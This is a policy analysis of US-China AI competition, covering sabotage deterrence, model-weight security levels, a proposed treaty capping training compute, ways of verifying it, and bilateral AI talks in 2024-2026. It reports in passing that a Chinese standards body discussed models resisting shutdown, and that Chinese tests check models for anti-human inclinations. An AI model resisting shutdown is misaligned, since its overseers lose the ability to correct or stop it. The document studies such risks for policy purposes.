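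Technical knowledge helps a government decide which signs to look for, but its chance of seeing them depends on which country it is watching. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic counter-intelligence. Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing model weights, but not about the models they hold back. Beijing could probably learn more about American laboratories than Washington could about Chinese ones.

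Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it, and that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. David Abecassis had already pointed out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this second claim is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to obtain the inspections. Ordinary espionage might give Beijing the information it needs without inspections, since American laboratories are poorly protected, but it would help Washington less.

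Whether sabotage would do enough damage is mainly a question for engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that the supply chains behind them are fragile. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause little more than delays. A developer that discovers interference can go back to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them, though he admits the sample is small.

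Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND added a military objection in March 2025. As Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they judged that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because a rival that had to protect everything would have less to spend on research. That should satisfy someone who mainly wants more time for safety work, but it offers less to a government that fears permanent domination, because that government would face the same danger a year later.

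Both governments would also need a rough idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which a huge number of AIs are designing their own successors. MIRI's Abecassis objects that developers approach that point gradually, in steps too small to justify an attack individually, and that a government waiting for it would have very little time to act. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies.

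A vague threat works only if the other side takes it seriously, which depends on that side's experience with the government making the threat. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, as Delaney notes, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff. Knowing how Beijing worded its warnings before past uses of force might help tell the two apart, while engineering expertise would not.

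The assumption that retaliation would stay limited is the most dangerous one to get wrong. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that anxious monitoring by each side would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates this danger and that critics wrongly blame the policy meant to reduce it. They have a point that poor intelligence would make any such race tense, but a policy of sabotage adds attacks. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

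The long nuclear peace is also a weak precedent for MAIM. Mazarr points out that under mutual assured destruction, both sides held back because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on governments being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and say critics should not judge one by the standards of the other. In that case, the success of nuclear deterrence is no evidence that sabotage deterrence would work.

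Rendall and colleagues warn that secret attacks could also lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because a government might enter it without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

### What Beijing would have to believe

Delaney splits the prediction into three conditions and gives a probability for each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

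Two of the three conditions concern China. If a specialist persuaded Delaney to put both at 90%, his overall estimate would rise to about 49%. At 40% each, it would fall to about 10%. His forecast could therefore vary about fivefold depending on what he learned about Beijing, even if his view of Washington stayed the same.

There is little published evidence on Chinese views. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones, but offer no Chinese evidence for this. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Beijing sees a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than an approaching moment of profound disadvantage. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

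Qing Yuan, in a *Qiushi* essay more recent than these accounts, worried about people losing control of AI and did not describe an American superintelligence subduing China. Either fear could lead to sabotage under Hendrycks's argument. But a government that mainly feared loss of control would have more reason to accept a limit on both countries, because the limit would remove that danger.

Beijing might also have less to fear than the argument supposes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and add other ways of delivering its weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of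 AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney had already questioned whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could multiply a small lead before the other side caught up.

Karl Mueller writes in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the truth about it. He suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans build AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. If so, it would want to spy on American laboratories, not sabotage them. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND researchers conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. If they are right, the likelier attacker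 is the country that wins the race, which is the target under MAIM.

These judgements about Beijing lead to different advice. Mueller wants the United States to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI while China feels insecure. Delaney suggests that people who favour a MAIM standoff should make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence and more worried about them. A diplomat could do some of both by talking about the risk of losing control of AI and saying little about American supremacy.

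### Why a lead needs guarding

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that its Chinese rivals would take 12 months to match, and a Chinese agency copies the weights after three. The American lead lasts three months. It would still last three if export controls had stretched the 12 months to 18, and it would never grow much longer if the agency could copy every later model as quickly. The developer also couldn't spend the other nine months on safety work and stay ahead. People who want America to win and people who want time for caution therefore both have reason to protect the weights. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

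America would keep part of its lead after a theft, because China would still need chips to run the stolen model. Given America's sevenfold advantage in compute, China could run only about a seventh as many copies if both countries used the same share of their chips. That would matter most if AI systems were doing the research, since more copies could try more ideas. Export controls therefore protect the lead in compute, while security protects the lead in models.

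Plans to protect model weights usually start from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

| Level | Type of attack | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
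| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each type of attacker. They also described five security levels, based on which attackers a laboratory could stop. A laboratory at level 3 should be able to stop most criminal syndicates but not a determined foreign government. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes the report, which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote.

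A rival could also steal the methods behind a model. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same approach to these methods and describes 44 ways of obtaining them. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND still considers the problem manageable, and says its measures for the lower levels resemble good industry practice that many leading developers may already follow.

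### The conflict between the two plans

Sabotage deterrence requires Beijing to be able to see what a laboratory is doing and interfere with it, but security that keeps Chinese spies out makes both harder. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney goes further and suggests that people who favour the standoff should not pursue level 5 security. Effective cyberattacks would then remain possible, so a worried government would be less likely to use missiles.

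Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would be unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their best models. Delaney observes that if China could keep stealing American models, a large lead might never form, and China would have no need to attack.

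Poor security is a risky way to reassure Beijing, however, because it also lets in criminals and other governments. Delaney's advice would still allow protection up to level 4, which should stop most attacks, including routine operations by capable states. Engineers may also be able to prevent theft while allowing some inspection. A laboratory could limit how much data leaves its servers, which makes large files of weights hard to steal, and still let inspectors confirm that a training run is under way. But an outsider who could tell what the run was for would probably learn something worth stealing.

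A planner's view of China changes the recommendation only at level 5. Protecting the weights up to level 4 makes sense whatever China intends. Building to level 5 makes sense for a planner who expects China to steal the weights if it can and doubts that it would launch missiles if it couldn't. A planner who thinks sabotage deterrence is real and useful has a reason to stop short of level 5.

### What specialists can write down

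Thieves reuse their methods against thousands of organisations, so investigators can learn from one break-in how to prevent the next. Nevo and colleagues could put much of that experience into a report, which an engineer with no intelligence background can use to check whether a laboratory has the protections a given security level requires. A developer needs people with security experience to keep the standards current and test its defences, but it does not need a China specialist to decide whether to restrict access to its servers.

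Specialists have written down some knowledge of deterrence too. Abecassis drew on Mazarr's earlier work to make a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the threatening government must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two more require the threatening government to be believably able and willing to act. The last two require the threatened harm to outweigh the rival's gains and the rival to respond to incentives. Abecassis works at an AI safety organisation and used the list to raise several of the same objections as RAND's security scholars.

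A checklist can show that a threat must be credible, but not whether Xi Jinping would believe a particular American threat or whether an American president would back down after a Chinese one. There are few past cases, and none in which one nuclear power attacked another's AI industry. Abecassis ends by calling for more attention to how American and Chinese attitudes to risk differ.

Written standards also leave their users to judge which attackers to prepare for. RAND describes its framework for protecting algorithmic insights as conditional because it sets out only what a developer would need to stop a given attacker. The same Chinese agency could mount a level 4 or a level 5 operation, depending on how much its leaders wanted the weights. Level 5 security is expensive and would slow research, so it helps to know how high a priority Beijing gives to stealing American models compared with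 its other intelligence goals. Someone who follows China's security services could estimate this better, and would probably learn more from whom those services have tried to recruit than from speeches about AI.

Some security scholars prefer policies that don't depend on such estimates. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course the race takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Mueller had earlier explained that defensive measures mostly work by making the target harder to damage, without any promise or threat. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can pick whatever weak point remains. Mazarr also puts resilience at the centre of his alternative to MAIM, but he adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that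 the countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough on their own.

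## Proposals for a treaty limiting advanced AI

The mutual promises not to attack AI projects that Mazarr proposed would leave the United States and China free to keep building more powerful AI. MIRI wants both countries to stop, and in November 2025 it published a full text for them to sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier version, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relied on a strong central authority. The November text leaves much of the work of checking compliance to American and Chinese intelligence agencies, because MIRI thinks both governments will insist on doing their own checks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still presents the November text as the current draft.

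### The terms

The draft would ban any training run larger than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list.

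Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep using their chips remotely. Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Signatories would also ban or monitor research that makes training much cheaper or improves AI chips.

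An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, signatories could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

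Almost every term raises one question for engineers and another for people who know the governments.

| Term | Question for engineers | Question about governments |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | Would models below it stay safe? | Would Beijing accept a limit while America has more chips? |
| Register of chip clusters | How small a hidden cluster could outsiders find? | Would Chinese agencies report their own chips? |
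| Inspectors in data centres | Could they tell training from ordinary use? | Would Beijing let Americans in? |
| Limits on research | Could better methods make the ceiling useless? | Could a Chinese researcher safely report a violation? |
| Force against violators | What would it take to disable a project? | Would the country under attack hold back? |

### Finding a hidden cluster

The drafters calculated how quickly a secret cluster could reach the ceiling, and judged how easily outsiders could find one of each size.

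| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips is an awkward size for the treaty. It would have cost roughly $30 million in 2025, uses about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, and could finish a banned training run in under two weeks. One such run would probably not be a disaster, because the drafters set the ceiling below the level they considered dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

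But training methods improve, and the drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do now, and intelligence agencies that could probably find the larger project might miss the smaller one. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The research ban is harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers could break it. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work.

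*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to look for hidden clusters. Satellites can photograph buildings and measure their heat, suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment can report what they sold and to whom, and social media posts sometimes reveal construction projects. Inspectors could also check a data centre for hidden rooms by comparing its design with the finished building, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear plants. These methods work best together, because inspectors may need to visit a site to settle a suspicion raised by a satellite image.

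Satellites would probably be more useful than sales records for finding AI chips in China. The drafters think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country, and the higher figure would be enough for 100 secret clusters of 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's records would not show where those chips ended up. Huawei's records might show where its own chips went, but Washington badly underestimated how many Huawei had to sell in 2025. Chinese police and tax officials could probably trace most of these chips if their government told them to, so how hard the chips are to find depends partly on whether Beijing would give that order.

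The draft also requires every cluster above 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days, though its drafters expect registering the smallest clusters to take until the second year. Both countries would therefore start out in breach, and each would have to decide whether the other was cheating or just slow. An arms-control lawyer would probably replace the single deadline with staged ones, starting with the largest sites, an option the drafters discuss.

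### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training, so inspectors could make large training runs impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because inspectors can learn little from a site's electricity use if it also hosts other power-hungry work. It rates this separation as highly feasible within one to two years. It also recommends keeping AI chips away from sensitive military bases, where foreign inspectors might see secrets.

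Special hardware could eventually replace some of the inspectors. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it could confirm how much compute and data a training run used and the size of the resulting model. Governments could then check that every publicly available model came from a declared run. The hardware would reveal nothing about data centres that lacked it, and a government that cheated would be unlikely to publish its model. The drafters cite an estimate that chip-based controls that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until the technology is ready, the draft requires people on site or chips switched off.

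The largest gap concerns models that already exist. It is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not being used for forbidden research. The drafters thought this was tolerable in August 2025 because models then did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since become far more capable, so inspectors would now need to know what existing models are being used for, which the drafters concede would require more invasive measures.

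The technical evidence therefore favours an early agreement that starts with the largest clusters, because hidden projects get smaller and existing models get more useful every year. This is true whatever Beijing thinks, but the evidence doesn't show whether Beijing would sign.

### China's record in arms control

The closest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve an American advantage in weapons data. Chinese negotiators objected to inspections based on a country's own spying, since the United States had much better satellites, and they pressed for a high bar for approving inspections. The final text allows such intelligence but requires 30 of the 51 members of the executive council to approve an inspection. China stopped testing in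 July 1996 and signed that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked in *Social States* (2008) why China had signed a popular treaty that hurt its relative military position. He concluded that China mainly wanted to avoid looking like the country that had blocked it. MIRI's draft treaty would begin with two members, so Beijing would feel much less of that pressure.

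China has also accepted international inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and inspectors have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. The IAEA inspects some of China's civilian nuclear plants. Beijing is much warier of inspections based on American accusations. In 1993 Washington insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and the United States refused to apologise.

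Beijing does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University explained the reasoning in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). A small force can deter a much stronger enemy as long as that enemy can't be sure of destroying all of it in a first strike, and secrecy creates that doubt. China has remained secretive even though its arsenal is no longer small. The Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Their discovery gives some hope that large data centres could also be found from space, but it suggests that Beijing would not have announced the silos itself.

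Under the draft treaty, China would give the United States the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster. The draft adds that "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A Chinese military planner would probably see this information as a list of targets.

China has mostly refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons while it has fewer than its rivals. When the first Trump administration wanted it to join talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States, which had more than ten times as many warheads, came down to China's level. China and the United States held arms-control consultations in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement could stall for the same reason, even if both sides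 were happy with its terms.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that China's nuclear build-up reflects its top leaders' beliefs about power and Western hostility more than a worked-out military strategy. If so, agreement among Chinese and American scientists about the dangers of AI would matter less than many of them hope.

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to AI because Beijing might fear losing the deterrent it already has, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to give up. The draft treaty's ceiling on training would bring American companies down to a level that Chinese companies have already passed. That comes close to meeting Fu's condition, although the draft would not do the same for chips.

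### What Beijing has proposed for AI

China's public statements on AI, collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), are friendlier to international rules than its nuclear record is. In 2023 the foreign ministry supported creating an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. In July 2026 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In September a Chinese standards body wrote that AI's progress might outrun human control, and discussed reports of models resisting shutdown.

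MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. They show that its officials discuss loss of control openly, but none of the official ones proposes a ceiling on training or a pause. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian report. The research group Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

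*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to competition and technological progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern but gave priority to AI that would stimulate growth.

Chinese experts who want cooperation also ask for less than MIRI does. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests emergency contact points, joint work against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyberattacks. Xiao adds that the Chinese government has published no clear agenda for its talks with Washington. MIRI's drafters imagine similar small steps leading up to their agreement, and the two governments have agreed to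 one of them, a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Even a willing government might struggle to carry out the agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has a body that combines the skill to test models, authority over national security, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. The draft would require that combination immediately, because inspectors would have to judge training code on the spot and report to people who could act on their findings.

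### Whether a shared danger would be enough

In 2023 a writer living in China disputed some AI safety researchers' hopes that Beijing's new AI guidelines were a sign China might join a treaty. The writer, who concluded that "China wants to win," replied that these were domestic rules on data and training, and that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting nuclear disarmament. The writer also argued that no scientist would urge a friend in the Politburo to support a treaty while Washington was trying to cripple Chinese AI.

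The writer cited few sources, as one reader complained, and Chinese officials now talk about losing control of AI in terms that would have been surprising in 2023. The main prediction has been more accurate. Official statements still don't call for a pause, and the foreign ministry responded to American warnings much as the writer would have expected.

Another reader answered that Beijing could want limits on AI without worrying about human extinction. If it sees powerful AI as a threat to political stability, including AI built in America, it might gladly limit its own companies in exchange for limits on American ones. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, self-interest also favors a pause when the feared harm is great enough. They do not claim that self-interest is sufficient in practice, because a lack of ways to verify an agreement could still prevent one.

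Inspections matter most if each government would pause only when it was sure that the other had, as MIRI's drafters seem to expect. If both were afraid enough to pause regardless, they would need inspections mainly to stop private companies and other countries.

### Clauses a China specialist would rewrite

A specialist would probably look first at the treaty's rules on the use of force. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so Beijing could veto any inspection in China. A military strike does not need the council's consent, so Beijing could not veto an American strike. Any signatory with credible evidence could act alone after trying other measures, or immediately in an emergency, and the other signatories would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the attacker could block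 a finding against itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for these inspections, has nearly the reverse rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Beijing would probably resist that, given its position in the test-ban talks. One possible compromise comes from the Soviet-American missile treaties, which let each side make a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. Negotiators could offer Beijing a small quota of this kind and drop the right to strike signatories. The drafters consider the threat of force essential to the agreement. But they also say that no agreement can stop a country from defending itself, so removing the clause might weaken the agreement less than they fear.

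The limits on chips would need as much work. The council could cap yearly production at little more than what is needed to replace old chips, and signatories would restrict research into better ones. This would make America's sevenfold lead in compute and Huawei's technical disadvantage permanent. Washington would also have a veto over sales of chipmaking machines to China. In return, Chinese companies could buy American chips with a presumption of approval, which would undo much of the current export controls. Someone who had watched Beijing discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 would expect it to ask instead for the machines, or for a cap on each country's total stock of chips that narrowed the gap over time, even though a technical analyst might consider the original offer generous.

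The whistleblower rules would require China to let its citizens report secret projects to a body that shares everything with the United States, and would require other signatories to offer them asylum. Chinese security officials would see this as closer to espionage than almost any other provision. The draft also lets a researcher's own government supervise interviews with foreign inspectors, so a Chinese scientist might have to answer American questions in front of a Chinese official. A specialist would expect little from such interviews and rely more on tracking chips and electricity use.

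Taiwan is harder to leave out of a treaty, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear safeguards. But the nuclear arrangement dates from before Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984. This time Beijing would help write the terms, and it would object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. Beijing would also share control of a body that could halt production in Taiwanese factories, which Taipei and Washington would be unlikely to accept.

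Changing the membership might make the agreement easier for China to sign. China's proposals put the United Nations at the centre, and according to Johnston, China accepted the test ban because it faced the prospect of standing alone against many countries. A two-member council would give China equal standing with the United States, which its leaders might value, but other governments would have no say in the decisions. A specialist might keep the two vetoes and present the agreement through the United Nations.

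Finally, Beijing would have to believe that Washington would stay in the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The draft would require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters, but it is hard to imagine an American president doing so. The draft also mentions switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. China could then rely on the hardware instead of American promises, but each country would have to accept that its rival could turn off much of its AI industry at any time.

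## Finding Chinese counterparts and holding official talks

Before Washington and Beijing can negotiate about AI, each needs to know whom to talk to. In late 2023 the United States and Britain founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. Several other governments followed, but China did not, so a British official who wanted to compare test results with a Chinese counterpart in 2024 had no obvious person to approach. Choosing badly could have meant a year of meetings with an institution that had no influence, or revealing Western testing methods to a laboratory that works for the Chinese military.

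### Five institutions instead of one

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (October 2024) tried to solve this problem by searching public sources for government-linked Chinese institutions that did similar work to the American and British institutes in technical research (including evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do), standards and international cooperation. It recommended five institutions.

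| Institution | What it is | Best suited to | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Fangsheng, a platform for testing models |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research laboratory | Research, evaluations and international cooperation | A safety test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
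| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | A 2024 risk framework that includes loss of human control |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | A forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed laboratory that builds large models | International cooperation | Meetings of Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks |

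Much of the mapping's value is in details that the table leaves out. CAICT's Fangsheng platform tests models for "safety", which includes gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", a phrase that may mean something different to a Chinese ministry than to a British one. It also checks whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-human inclinations", which the researchers thought might reflect worry about losing control of AI. Companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. An American would need to read the test questions in Chinese to know what a passing model had been tested for.

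TC260's documents are also easy to misread. An early draft of its technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on that technical standard did not mention them. Someone who had translated only the early version would have overestimated Chinese regulators' commitment to dealing with these risks.

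Security knowledge changed one recommendation. The researchers advised that the Peng Cheng Lab was a less suitable partner because of its close links to the Chinese military. Its publications on AI safety alone would make it look like a good partner, and its director, Gao Wen, has spoken out about severe risks from AI accidents.

### An association without a laboratory

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

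A few Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures joined the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made the subject more respectable in China. Once Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes, Chinese experts with good foreign connections wanted a body that could talk to those institutes and that Beijing would accept. The most prominent of these experts are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

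It is a network of existing organisations, like the institutes in Canada, France and India. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy, so the mapping had identified most of the important participants four months before the launch. The mapping's list did not point to the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little history in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center might provide administrative support, or might be there to represent economic development among the many people concerned with safety.

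The association has little formal authority and no evident power to compel companies. It mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself. They believe its leaders' claim that the government supports it, but could not establish the exact relationship. The loose structure suits Beijing, which can take part in international meetings without putting one institution in charge or imposing new rules on its companies.

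Understanding even the name takes someone who reads Chinese. In Chinese it is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and does not suggest an organisation with powers of its own. A foreign government that wants to compare testing methods would probably do better to approach CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab directly. One that wants a warning to reach senior officials might prefer to go through Fu Ying or Xue Lan.

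### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the association existed. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

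That November Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count both events as progress. The nuclear statement was the more concrete of the two, but it was easy for Washington to make because the United States already had the same policy for its own weapons. The statement also included no way to check that either side kept to it.

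Official contact resumed under President Trump. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's CISS. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

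The Treasury took charge on the American side. Reuters reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the delegation, according to Quartz (2026). In September the two countries' trade teams discussed AI alongside economic issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A planner who had expected the talks to be between the American institute that tests AI models and a Chinese one would have been wrong. The governments may have used the trade teams because they already met regularly and reported to people close to both leaders, but it is not the teams' job to test AI models.

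### Two versions of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the agreements. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese wording is from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

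| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
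| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two versions differ little in substance. The difference between "by" and "in" would matter only if the next exchange had happened early. The difference in name is more awkward. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout its English text.

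The American term could mislead people on both sides, because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general while researchers use it more narrowly. A Chinese lawyer who read it in the narrower sense might conclude that the channel covered no system now in use. Beijing's wording avoids that problem, and a specialist would treat it as the better guide to what Chinese officials think they have agreed to.

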